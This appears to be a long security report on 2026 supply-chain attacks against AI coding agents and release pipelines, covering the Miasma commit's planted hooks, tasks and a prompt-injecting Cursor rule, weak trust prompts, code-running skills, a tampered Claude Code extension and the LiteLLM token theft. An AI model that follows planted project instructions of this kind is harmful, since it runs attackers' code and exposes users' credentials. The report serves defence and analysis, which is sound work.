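Lockfiles, script blocks and waiting periods only help when a package manager fetches something. An attacker can avoid the package manager by adding settings to a repository that make a coding agent or editor run a command when someone opens the project. On 5 June 2026, an attacker did this to a Microsoft repository as part of a campaign called Miasma.

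### Commands that run when a session starts

Many coding agents read settings from the project's folder as well as the user's own folder. Teams commit the project settings so that everyone works with the same rules and tools. In Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, the settings can include hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments. Anthropic documents hooks for the start and end of a session and for each turn of the conversation. According to the security company Tenable, developers use start-up hooks to prepare an environment, load credentials or check the versions of their tools.

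The harness runs a start-up hook before the user types anything. The model doesn't propose the command, so its training to resist malicious instructions makes no difference. Claude Code also runs the hook without a separate request for the user's approval.

VS Code has an older equivalent, a task that runs when a folder opens. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* lists the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler among the tools whose configuration files can contain shell commands.

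### The commit to Azure/durabletask

Miasma is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware whose source code TeamPCP published in May 2026. According to Tenable, the Miasma campaign compromised at least 89 npm packages between 1 and 5 June, some of which had valid provenance attestations. On 5 June, the attacker pushed a commit to Azure/durabletask, the repository for a Microsoft framework for long-running workflows.

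*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a commit that added five files and altered no source code, although its message described a code change. The attacker backdated the commit to March 2020 and included a marker in the message so that the pipeline would skip its checks. One file was a 4.6 MB script that collected credentials, and the other four were meant to start it.

| Tool | What the attacker planted | When the script would run |
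|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A start-up hook | When a session starts in the project |
| Gemini CLI | A start-up hook | When a session starts in the project |
| VS Code | An automatic task | When the folder opens |
| Cursor | A rule, applied to every file, that presented the script as a required set-up step | When the agent follows the rule |

Only the Cursor rule is a prompt injection, so it fails if the model refuses or the user rejects the command. The other three routes don't depend on a model following instructions. The script was already in the repository, which avoided a download from the attacker's server that a network filter might have blocked. Cloning the repository was safe as long as nobody opened it in one of these tools.

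The same contributor's account was also linked to an earlier attack. On 19 May, someone used a stolen token to upload three malicious versions of the durabletask Python package to PyPI. Kurmi suggests that Microsoft had not fully replaced the contributor's credentials, or that the worm had stolen new ones. He also says the attacker may have used someone else's token and forged the author's name, which would contradict his statement that the same account was used in both attacks. On 5 June, GitHub also blocked the contributor's personal copy of a related project, which supports the link to the account but doesn't show how the attacker regained access.

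### Why GitHub disabled 73 repositories

Hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four Microsoft organisations within 105 seconds. In its interface, GitHub gave the reason as a breach of its terms of service. Kurmi infers from the speed that an automated abuse system disabled them in response to the attack. All 16 similar Azure Functions repositories he checked were still available, so GitHub had not blocked everything with a related name.

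Kurmi identifies the planted files only in durabletask, so the evidence doesn't show that all 73 repositories were infected. Microsoft first told users that the problem was a violation of GitHub's policy, then 12 minutes later called it an "internal management issue". GitHub may have disabled every repository that a compromised account could change. This would explain why the list mixes Azure Functions tools with sample projects and documentation for Windows drivers, but this is a guess.

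The shutdown itself broke every pipeline that used Azure's official action for deploying functions, which was in one of the 73 repositories. Kurmi recommends pinning the action to a commit once it returns. Pinning protects against a moved tag, as it did in the Trivy attack, but it wouldn't have kept these pipelines running, because the runner fetches a pinned commit from the same repository.

### What the user had agreed to

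Kurmi warns that the script runs the moment someone opens the repository, but Claude Code and VS Code should first ask whether the user trusts the folder. According to Blake Crosley, Claude Code checks whether the user has already trusted the folder, and asks if not, before it reads the project's settings and runs the start-up hooks. A bug in early 2026 let the project's settings take effect before Claude Code asked, but Anthropic had fixed it by March, so it doesn't explain Miasma.

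Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) reproduces the prompt that Claude Code showed in May, a month before the attack. The prompt included the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. It didn't list the commands that the project's settings would start. The default answer was yes, and pressing Enter accepted it.

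Adversa was mainly concerned with MCP servers. A project can also define these, and they start as ordinary programs with the user's full permissions. Claude Code's older prompt warned about these servers and let the user trust the folder with them turned off. Of the other command-line agents Adversa tested, Gemini CLI listed each server by name, Cursor's agent gave a general warning about them, and GitHub's Copilot CLI didn't mention them. All of them defaulted to "trust".

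A better trust prompt might not have helped much with durabletask. The repository belonged to Microsoft's official Azure organisation, so a developer who was asked whether to trust it had good reason to say yes. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* explains that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder once also covers later changes to it. People who already worked on the project therefore probably weren't asked at all, and they were the most likely to hold credentials for it.

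Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* describes a Restricted Mode that blocks automatic tasks in folders the user hasn't trusted. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* reported that Cursor, an editor based on VS Code, had this protection off by default. Users who hadn't turned it on could have run a task like Miasma's just by opening the folder that contained it.

Opening every new folder in Restricted Mode would interrupt a lot of normal work in VS Code. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reports that a member of the VS Code team suggested turning the mode on without asking the user in risky places, such as temporary folders. The same developer doubted that VS Code would ever do this everywhere, partly because it would confuse users.

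Attackers have also persuaded people to accept the trust prompt. In the Contagious Interview campaign, fake recruiters asked developers to clone and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a malicious task from it.

#### No prompt in a pipeline

No one is present in a CI/CD pipeline to answer a trust prompt. Adversa found that Anthropic's official GitHub action for Claude Code skips the prompt and automatically enables the MCP servers that a project defines. An attacker could therefore add a server to a pull request and have it run when the pipeline starts Claude Code on that branch. In a test on its own repository, Adversa used this method to send the runner's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address.

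Pull requests from outsiders put a project's secrets at risk mainly if the project uses `pull_request_target`, as Trivy and Nx did, and also fetches the proposed code. Adversa recommends running Claude Code in pipelines only on branches whose changes someone has already reviewed.

### What the vendors have changed

Anthropic rejected Adversa's report because it considers that a user who accepts the trust prompt has consented to the project's whole configuration. Adversa accepts that Anthropic can define consent this way but objects that Anthropic doesn't tell users what they are consenting to. That objection seems right, especially since the older prompt gave users more information.

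Anthropic has fixed several narrower problems. Until October 2025, a project's MCP servers could start before the trust prompt appeared. Until January 2026, a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's requests, which carry the user's credentials, from Anthropic to an attacker's address. Adversa AI argues that Anthropic keeps blocking individual settings when it should review every setting a repository can control.

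OpenAI has gone further with hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Codex now asks the user to review each hook separately, after asking about the folder. It stores a hash of the hook's definition and asks again if the definition changes. The hash doesn't cover the script that the hook starts, so an attacker could replace the script without changing the approved hook. Miasma's hooks would have suited this attack, since each was a single short command that started a separate file.

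Datadog then looked for ways to run code without a hook. In Codex, it defined an MCP server in the project's settings, and Codex started the server as soon as the trusted project opened. In Claude Code, Datadog changed the list of folders that the system searches for programs. Claude Code runs Git at start-up to learn about the repository, so the altered list made it run a program called git that Datadog had put in the project. That program could then call the real Git so that the session continued normally. Both methods ran code before the user entered a prompt.

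Anthropic has since changed how Claude Code finds the programs it starts itself. From 9 November, it ignores relative and network folders in the search list, but the release notes mention this only for Windows (Anthropic, 2026). Datadog's example used the folder layout of macOS and Linux, so the change may not stop it on those systems.

The same release loosened a different control. A plugin can now include a mod, which is code that runs inside Claude Code's own process. In the modes where Claude Code doesn't ask the user about each action, mods that Claude writes turn on without asking for approval. A mod's tool calls also no longer prompt the user, even if the user has set a rule to ask, though rules that forbid a tool still apply. An attacker who used prompt injection to get the agent to write a mod might therefore get code running inside Claude Code.

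### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People share skills much as they share packages. A model can treat a suspicious instruction in a README as a sign of attack, but malicious instructions are harder to spot in a skill because it consists of instructions the user has chosen to install.

Some skills also run code before the model can judge them. In Claude Code, a skill can contain a command whose output the harness inserts into the instructions. Datadog's earlier research showed that the harness runs this command before the model sees the resulting instructions. Training a model against prompt injection can help it resist malicious text in a skill, but can't stop a command that has already run. Datadog Security Labs also found a malicious skill in circulation called Clawsights, which posed as a leaderboard for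 Claude Code users.

A project's subfolders can contain skills, so copying in a library or example could add one. Since 6 November, if the user has turned on the sandbox for shell commands, Claude Code loads a subfolder's skills only when the user starts a session in that subfolder or moves to it. This restriction doesn't apply without the sandbox.

A malicious instruction file can also be outside any project or skill. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a case that the security company Forever Security published in October. A text file in someone's Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package.

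### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, some Cursor users who installed or updated the Claude Code extension received a version that an attacker had altered. The attacker had replaced the copies cached by Cursor's extension marketplace, leaving Anthropic's original code unchanged.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that Cursor used for training and running models. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions that Cursor had shared for model training. Most of the records were from 2025, and a few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

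The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the Cursor staff's online services, and found archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials there. One of these credentials let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache. At each step, the attacker found a credential in data that someone had stored for another purpose.

Cursor gets its extensions from Open VSX, the marketplace where an attacker had uploaded the altered Trivy extension in February. This time, the malicious files were never on Open VSX. An Anthropic employee said the versions in Anthropic's official channels were also unaffected. Cursor found no changes to other extensions, the Cursor program or its official updates. A user could therefore have checked the publisher's name and the version number and still installed the malware. Comparing the cached file's hash with that of the original on Open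 VSX should have revealed the change.

#### About 11 hours online

Cursor's *Security notice* says the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The notice lists only version 2.1.313, but Cursor's later update adds 2.1.312. Cursor says up to 5,000 users may have received either version. This upper limit is based on requests for the files, so the code may have run on fewer machines.

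The extension collected the computer's name, the user's name and Git email address, the folders in use and the names of environment variables, but not their values. It then tried to set up lasting access to the machine:

- It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that could log in.
- It tried to turn on the computer's SSH service, which accepts remote logins.
- It tried to open a connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could log in, and scheduled scripts to restore that connection about once a minute.

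Turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which Cursor doesn't normally have, so Cursor concludes that the attacker couldn't have logged in to most machines. That seems right for a laptop with the service turned off. But if a developer had already enabled remote logins, the attacker's key and connection might have been enough to log in.

Cursor worked with the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. It still told affected users to replace their credentials, since the attacker could have used a working login to read files that the extension itself did not. Uninstalling the extension was not enough either, because the scheduled scripts and the SSH key remained.

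### Agent settings as a place to find keys

Agents' settings files, like the session records in the Cursor case, add to the credentials stored around a developer's work. Anthropic says that a file in the user's home folder holds Claude Code's login session, the configuration of the user's MCP servers, and a record of which tools and projects the user has approved.

An MCP server that searches a company's database or issue tracker usually needs a key to access it. Codex, for example, lets users write the values of a server's environment variables directly into its settings file, so a developer who follows a set-up guide may leave a database key in plain text beside the login for the model. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that teams increasingly find access keys in the configuration of AI tools, though it gives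 no figures.

GitGuardian (2026) analysed a version of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware that began spreading on 4 August through keyv, an npm package for storing data. It reportedly reached more than 800 packages in about 15 hours. The malware looked for credentials in fixed lists of places, and those lists had grown since TeamPCP published the source code in May.

| Operating system | Locations in the May version | Locations in the August version |
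|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

The total of 469 combines the lists for three operating systems, so the malware checks fewer than that on any one computer. The longest list, for Linux, has 290 entries. If the malware has administrator rights on Linux, it also searches the home folders of all other users.

The new locations include settings for the agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Hermes. GitGuardian doesn't say how many of the locations belong to agents, and the list also grew to cover more pipeline software, cloud tools and cryptocurrency wallets. But the list shows that ordinary malware no longer needs to start an agent, as the Nx malware did, to find the files where agents store keys.

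Tenable reports that the same family of malware also searches the home folder for agents' settings files, and GitGuardian found that it alters the configuration of Claude and VS Code so that it can run again later. Three other malicious npm packages installed start-up hooks for Claude Code that ran each time the developer reopened the project.

Hooks in shared projects weaken the protection that npm 12 offers. The August malware relied on an install script, which npm 12 blocks by default. But if the script runs on one developer's older version of npm and adds a hook to a shared project, colleagues can receive the hook through Git without installing the package. GitGuardian describes a worm called ChainDrop that spread both this way and through 444 npm packages. Its hooks ran when a developer opened an infected branch or started a coding session.

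Anyone cleaning up after such an infection should check the agents' settings before replacing credentials. Otherwise a leftover hook can send the new ones to the attacker the next time a session starts.

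## LiteLLM, October 2026: an agent platform that held an owner's GitHub token

A company that runs its agents on a shared server keeps the agents' keys there, so a single break-in can expose them all, whereas the settings files on a laptop mostly hold one developer's keys. In October 2026, seven months after LiteLLM's March compromise, an attacker broke into such a server at the company and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker eventually used the token to make LiteLLM's own pipeline publish malware.

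### A platform for opening pull requests

The LiteLLM Agent Platform is an open-source tool for running coding agents on a company's own servers. LiteLLM opened it for public preview on 8 May 2026 and also ran a copy itself. The agents submitted their code changes as pull requests, which a program can only open if it logs in to GitHub, so LiteLLM gave the platform a token.

A GitHub organisation is a shared account that holds a company's repositories, which its owners fully control. According to Wang, who co-wrote LiteLLM's account of the attack, the platform's token came from GitHub's command-line tool and belonged to the organisation's owner. Nobody had restricted the token, and tokens of this type can't be restricted very far because their permission for private code covers every repository the person can reach. LiteLLM would have needed a different kind of credential to limit the agents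 to particular repositories.

The token also bypassed a check on GitHub's website, which asks owners to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes. The command-line tool gets its token after the person has passed two-factor authentication, and GitHub doesn't ask for confirmation again when a program uses that token.

### The key that nobody revoked

On 27 May, someone committed a settings file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to the company's copy of the agent platform. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but never revoked the master key.

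Overwriting a commit removes it from the branch, but GitHub can keep the old version and show it to anyone who has its hash. LiteLLM's account of the attack links to the overwritten commit. Anyone who copied the file before it was overwritten would also have had the key. Revoking the key was therefore the only dependable fix. Trying to log in with the key afterwards would have shown that it still worked, as the same test would have for Cline's npm token.

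It is unclear when the attacker found the key. The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days after LiteLLM published it, and the attacker used it to enter the platform and extract the owner's token.

### From the owner's token to the pipeline's secrets

The attacker used the token the same day. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker committed new pipeline jobs to temporary branches in two repositories between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC. The jobs sent the pipeline's secrets to a web address the attacker controlled. Within minutes, the attacker had deleted the records of both runs. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*, reported that the security company Socket uncovered the runs two days after the malicious release.

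The stolen secrets included command-line tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had apparently stored personal logins in its pipeline as well as in the agent platform. The attacker also got tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more secrets, mainly model providers' API keys.

### The altered release

After the March attack, LiteLLM had moved its releases into a separate repository from its tests. Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the move was meant to make the release credentials harder to reach.

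On 21 October, the attacker tried to change the release repository so that it would take LiteLLM's source code from a lookalike organisation, Berri-AI, instead of BerriAI. The repository's strict rules about who could approve changes initially stopped the attacker from merging the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed the change directly.

The Hacker News dates these changes to between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, or between 3 and 4 a.m. in California. LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0 to PyPI at about 11:40. An alert about the disabled restrictions would have given LiteLLM at least half an hour to react, if someone had been awake to read it. Automatically blocking releases for some hours after such a change might have worked better, provided the block couldn't also be turned off with the owner's token.

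### Why two approvals were not enough

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account was tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish more often, letting any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker held tokens for two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

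A rule like this is meant to have two people review a release, but GitHub can only check that two accounts took part. Here, the same pipeline had access to both engineers' tokens, so one theft was enough to get both.

The original rule would have been harder to satisfy, since the attacker had no access to the device. But Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove that rule too. LiteLLM believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens because an ordinary-looking approval would attract less attention in the logs than another rule change.

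On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that some statements in that post were inaccurate or incomplete, and the description of the controls as independent seems overstated. The restrictions on the release repository and the approval rule were separate obstacles for an ordinary engineer's account, but the owner's token could override both.

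Requiring approval is more useful against an owner's stolen token if the approval happens in a system where the token has no permissions. npm's optional approval before a release becomes public is an example, as long as the approver's login isn't stored with the other secrets.

### Two hours online

The release was on PyPI for about an hour and 43 minutes. The infected container images were available for just over two and a half hours, from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM says it learned of the malicious release only shortly before 13:00. It then had to wake the people with access to its container registry.

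*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four image tags that pointed to infected images: the version number, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". The last three move to a new image with each suitable release. A server set to fetch "main-stable" whenever it restarted could therefore have received the malware without anyone choosing to upgrade.

Like the March malware, this version ran whenever Python started and took SSH keys, as well as credentials for cloud services, Kubernetes and pipelines. It also collected passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools, and model provider keys stored in the LiteLLM proxy's database. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

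Wiz estimated that people and automated systems downloaded the package about 49,000 times (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). As in March, the download count doesn't show how many victims there were, and it seems to leave out the container images.

There is better evidence that the attacker used what the malware stole. About four and a half hours after the upload, and less than three hours after PyPI withdrew the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. A victim who waited until the next day to replace cloud keys was probably too late. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay. The attacker's search for model keys inside LiteLLM's own systems fits the same motive. By 26 October, no organisation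 had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

### What the agents needed and what the token allowed

To open a pull request, an agent only needs permission to read the code, save its changes on a branch and ask for a review. The table compares these permissions with those of the owner's token.

| Permission on GitHub | Did the agents need it? | What the owner's token allowed | How it mattered in the attack |
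|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Yes, in the repositories they worked on | Reading every repository in the organisation | The attacker could look anywhere for a way to the release |
| Push code | Yes, to new branches or to a fork | Pushing to any repository, and to protected branches after lifting the restrictions | The attacker changed the release repository |
| Open pull requests | Yes | Opening them anywhere, in the owner's name | Not needed once the attacker could push directly |
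| Change pipeline jobs | No, unless their task was to work on the pipeline | Adding or changing jobs in any repository | The attacker added jobs that sent out secrets |
| Merge changes | No, because a person was meant to review them | Merging without the required approval | The attacker bypassed the reviewers |
| Change a repository's protection rules | No | Relaxing or removing them | The attacker disabled the restrictions on the release repository |
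| Start or approve a release | No | Removing the rule that required approval | The attacker used the engineers' tokens instead |
| Delete records of pipeline runs | No | Deleting them in any repository | The attacker deleted records on both days |

The agents needed only the first three permissions, and only in some repositories. The other five made the attack much easier to carry out or hide.

### Which steps a narrower token would have stopped

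If LiteLLM had given the platform a narrower token, it would have worked only in the repositories where agents wrote code. Agents could have used it to read those repositories, push branches and open pull requests, but not to edit pipeline jobs or settings. The attacker could still have entered the platform with the master key and stolen this token.

GitHub would then have rejected the new jobs of 10 October, because a token needs a separate permission to change the files that define them. The attacker also couldn't have altered the release repository or disabled its restrictions, because the token wouldn't have covered that repository. The attack would have ended at the agent platform unless the attacker found another way to get more credentials.

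When someone opens a pull request from a branch in the same repository, GitHub runs the project's tests on the proposed code and can give the test jobs the repository's secrets. An attacker who isn't allowed to change a job can still change a test script that the job runs. If LiteLLM's test jobs received the engineers' tokens, the attacker could have stolen them this way.

Two maintainers' tokens would still have been dangerous. The release repository's rules had already blocked the attacker's first attempt to change it, but the attacker might have used one account to propose a malicious change to LiteLLM's source code and the other to approve it. Whether that would have worked depends on the main repository's rules. The change would at least have appeared in the project's public history, where others could notice it.

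LiteLLM could have prevented most of this exposure by having its agents push to a fork, since GitHub normally doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks. Keeping personal tokens out of the pipeline would have helped even more.

Even with a narrower token, the attacker could have read any private code in the permitted repositories and opened pull requests that looked like an agent's normal work. A busy reviewer might have merged one. Other keys stored on the platform would have been exposed regardless of the GitHub token's permissions.

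### A person's token or the agent's own

A personal token is convenient because it already exists and works everywhere its owner has access. The alternative is a service identity, an account or app that belongs to a program. GitHub lets an organisation install an app with specific permissions in selected repositories, so the program doesn't inherit the rights of whoever set it up.

A service identity also makes the logs more useful. Because the agents and the attacker both used the owner's token, GitHub recorded their actions under the owner's name, along with anything the owner did through the command-line tool. Under a service identity, a change to the release repository's protection rules would have stood out, because a program that opens pull requests has no reason to change those rules.

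The difference also matters during a clean-up. When LiteLLM suspected that an attacker had taken over GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its organisation except one account it was confident was safe. It could have disabled a separate agent identity without locking anyone out. But LiteLLM would still have needed to deal with the engineers' tokens, so a separate identity might not have prevented the wider shutdown in this case.

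Attackers can steal and misuse a service account's token as well as a person's. The token stolen from Trivy's pipeline belonged to an automation account, aqua-bot. If LiteLLM had created a service account and made it an owner, the attacker could have done almost everything described here.

### The platform as a store of credentials

For the attacker, the agent platform was a server that held a token with far too much access. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, writes that the incident "involved no model at all". The attacker used no prompt injection, and no model chose a bad package or leaked a secret. Better training or a stricter approval prompt for the agents would have made no difference.

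The token was there partly because an agent that works unattended can't ask a person to log in each time it needs GitHub, so someone has to store a login for it. As a company gives its agents more tasks, it tends to add keys for other services, and everyone who assigns work to the agents has to be able to reach the platform. A master key can then give anyone who finds it access to all the stored credentials.

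LiteLLM's proxy, also called a gateway, has a similar weakness. It stores the providers' keys so that each application doesn't need its own copy. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by Wiz of roughly 3,000 gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Some of these may have been test installations with nothing valuable on them. But Wiz also found two flaws in the software. One let outsiders open a session with a made-up token, and it worked on hundreds of public gateways. The other let someone with a login run code as the machine's administrator, and from there an attacker could steal cloud credentials.

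In March, LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy API keys from request headers into the gateway's spending logs and monitoring data. Anyone allowed to read those records could have seen keys they weren't meant to have.

A credential broker moves keys out of an agent's reach, but they are still stored somewhere. If LiteLLM's platform had hidden the owner's token from every agent but kept it where the master key could retrieve it, the attack would have worked just as well.

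## Short-lived pipeline credentials and their limits

The October attack on LiteLLM relied on long-lived credentials, including personal tokens stored in its pipeline. A pipeline can avoid storing most such credentials by proving to an outside service which job is running and receiving access that expires within minutes. A thief then can't keep a credential for later use, the way Cline's attacker kept an npm token for more than two weeks. But short-lived access does little against malicious code already running inside the release job.

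### Limiting what each job can reach

GitHub gives every job a token for its own repository. The workflow file, which defines a pipeline's jobs, can set that token's permissions separately for each job. A job that runs tests needs to read the code, and a job that answers comments needs to write comments, but neither needs to create tags or start a release.

GitHub withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests, but the `pull_request_target` trigger bypassed that protection in Trivy's case. Since June 2026, GitHub's standard checkout action has refused to fetch a fork's code under the most commonly exploited triggers unless the project opts out, according to GitHub's review of recent attacks. That default would probably have stopped the first attack on Trivy.

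A release job can also use a protected environment, a named set of secrets with rules about which jobs may use them. GitHub doesn't start the job until it meets those rules, which might require it to run from the main branch or get a person's approval.

GitHub runs each job on a new runner and deletes the runner afterwards, so malware can't stay there until a later job with better credentials. A company's own runner may keep files between jobs unless someone sets it up to be wiped. Even with disposable runners, the shared cache can carry files from one job to the next, as it did at Cline.

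GitHub is testing a network firewall for its runners too. For now it only logs outgoing traffic, which helps an investigation but doesn't block a theft.

### One exchange, from job to registry

Suppose the maintainers of the charting library use trusted publishing. They tell npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package, then give the release job permission to request OIDC tokens.

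When the job is ready to publish, the npm program on the runner requests a token from GitHub intended for the npm registry. GitHub returns a signed token containing facts about the job, called claims. The registry checks the signature, compares the claims with what the maintainers entered, and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The npm program uses this credential to upload the package.

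| Claim | Example | What npm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended recipient | The npm registry | Rejects a token meant for another service |
| Owner and repository name | chart-team/charts | Requires a match |
| Workflow file | release.yml | Requires a match |
| Environment | release | Requires a match if the maintainers entered one |
| Triggering event | A push to the repository | Rejects some events that outsiders can cause |
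| Branch | main | Doesn't compare it |
| Permanent owner and repository numbers | 123456 and 456789 | Ignored them until the first successful release, which led to the flaw disclosed in October |

GitHub (2025) listed the fields for the owner, repository, workflow file and environment when it introduced the feature in July 2025. PyPI and several other registries offer similar features.

Cloud providers use the same kind of token. An administrator writes a rule on a cloud role, and the provider grants temporary credentials to any job whose claims satisfy it. The rule usually tests the subject claim, which combines several facts in one string, for example `repo:octocat/my-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`. The rule can require a particular branch or accept every branch in the repository.

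Temporary credentials can do whatever their role allows until they expire. Trend Micro found that the malware in elementary-data, a Python tool for monitoring data, used any Amazon credentials it found to list the secrets in the account's central store and copy their contents. Those secrets were never on the runner's disk. If a role can read every secret in an account, a one-hour expiry gives little protection, because malware can copy the secrets in seconds.

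### elementary-data: a comment that started a release

The attacker published that malware on 24 April 2026 without first stealing a publishing credential. In *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, Sharma (2026) reconstructed the attack from the project's pipeline logs.

At 22:10 UTC, a GitHub account created two days earlier posted a comment on an open pull request. One of the project's jobs copied the text of new comments into a shell command, so the runner executed the attacker's code. The job's GitHub token could write to the repository and start other jobs.

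The attacker used this token to create a commit that added a malicious start-up file, then tagged the commit as a new version. The commit belonged to no branch, so rules protecting the main branch didn't apply. GitHub displayed it as "Verified", with the project's automation account as its author. In the Trivy attack, by contrast, the missing signature had been one of the few visible signs of forgery.

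The attacker then started the project's normal release job and gave it the new tag. The job built whatever the tag pointed to and uploaded version 0.23.3 to PyPI, ten and a half minutes after the comment. It also published a container image under the tag "latest". A user reported the malware about eight hours later. According to heise's *Script Injection and Data Theft*, the team removed it just over 11 hours after the upload.

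Trend Micro says the package received the project's cryptographic signature. That seems doubtful for the PyPI files, because Sharma found that the job logged in with a stored username and password, and the standard upload action creates attestations only with trusted publishing. The "Verified" label applied to the commit.

VPN Central's *Popular PyPI package elementary-data was compromised to steal developer secrets* reports that the maintainers deleted the faulty job and moved towards OIDC. OIDC removes a password that malware could steal, but it wouldn't have prevented this attack. The attacker ran the real release job in the real repository, so PyPI would have accepted the job's token. Removing the comment job's write access would have stopped the attack at the first step. A release environment that required a person's approval could have stopped it later, if the approver had noticed that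 nobody on the team had started the release.

### Mini Shai-Hulud: publishing from a job that failed

TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, already used trusted publishing when the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign attacked it on 11 May 2026. The campaign had attacked four packages from the software company SAP on 29 April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which the attacker published in about six minutes.

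TanStack's account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, begins with a check that measured the size of the built code. The check used `pull_request_target` and fetched and built code from outsiders' pull requests. The attacker's code planted altered files in the cache that the release job would load. Whoever wrote the check had deliberately given it read-only permissions, but these didn't stop it from writing to the cache. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it, which left little for a maintainer to notice.

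Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix and the release job started with the altered files. Its tests failed, so it skipped the publishing step, but the malware had already used the job's identity to get npm credentials and upload one malicious version of each package. Another merge had started a second run, where the malware uploaded the second set of malicious versions.

The account describes the malware requesting an OIDC token in one passage and reading one from the runner's memory in another. Either method would work because GitHub lets the whole job request tokens, not just its publishing step. Anything that runs in the job, including build tools and test dependencies, can therefore publish. One repository released all 42 packages, so the malware could publish every one of them.

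TanStack could have moved publishing into a separate job that only uploaded a finished package. Malware in the test job then couldn't have requested a token. It might still have altered the package before upload, but in this case the failed tests would have prevented the upload.

TanStack used two-factor authentication, trusted publishing and signed attestations, and these release controls all worked as designed. But TanStack concedes that it had never audited its `pull_request_target` jobs, although the pattern was long known to be dangerous. Endor Labs's description of TanStack as a target that "did everything right on paper" therefore fits the release controls but is too generous overall.

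TanStack's account also criticises trusted publishing for having no review of individual releases. That same month, GitHub introduced such a review, the optional human approval discussed earlier in Cline's case. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that since September a maintainer can approve a waiting release only after a malware scan has finished. For an attack like the one on TanStack, approving the waiting releases is better than approving the job before it starts. A maintainer who had just merged a harmless fix would probably have approved the job, but 42 releases from a failed run would have looked suspicious.

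Outside researchers reported the packages within about half an hour, and TanStack had no alert of its own. By then the malware was spreading. On each machine, it looked for npm credentials and other packages the victim maintained. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for software builds, says the malware reached more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also hit that day. Its outside investigators found no evidence that the attackers had altered the code the company delivers to users.

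### A release file on any branch

On 1 June, an attacker got malicious packages past trusted publishing without using a cache. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) examines the compromise, which affected more than 30 npm packages from Red Hat and began the Miasma campaign. The attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and pushed a fake release workflow to short-lived branches. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename, which both matched, and issued publishing credentials. Red Hat's protection of its main branch did not help because the attacker never touched that branch.

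npm has no field for the branch, but maintainers can restrict it indirectly. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends filling in the optional environment name and configuring "both halves". On npm, the maintainers require an environment called, for example, "release". On GitHub, they allow only the main branch to use it. If they do only the first half, an attacker can write the environment's name into the false workflow.

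This would not have stopped the TanStack attack, where the malware ran in a job on the main branch.

### What a provenance attestation proves

npm creates a provenance attestation automatically when a public project uses trusted publishing. The attestation names the repository, the workflow and the commit behind a package, and anyone can check that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't vouch for what the code does. TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations, and every fact in them was true. The official release job really had produced the packages, with the attacker's code running inside it.

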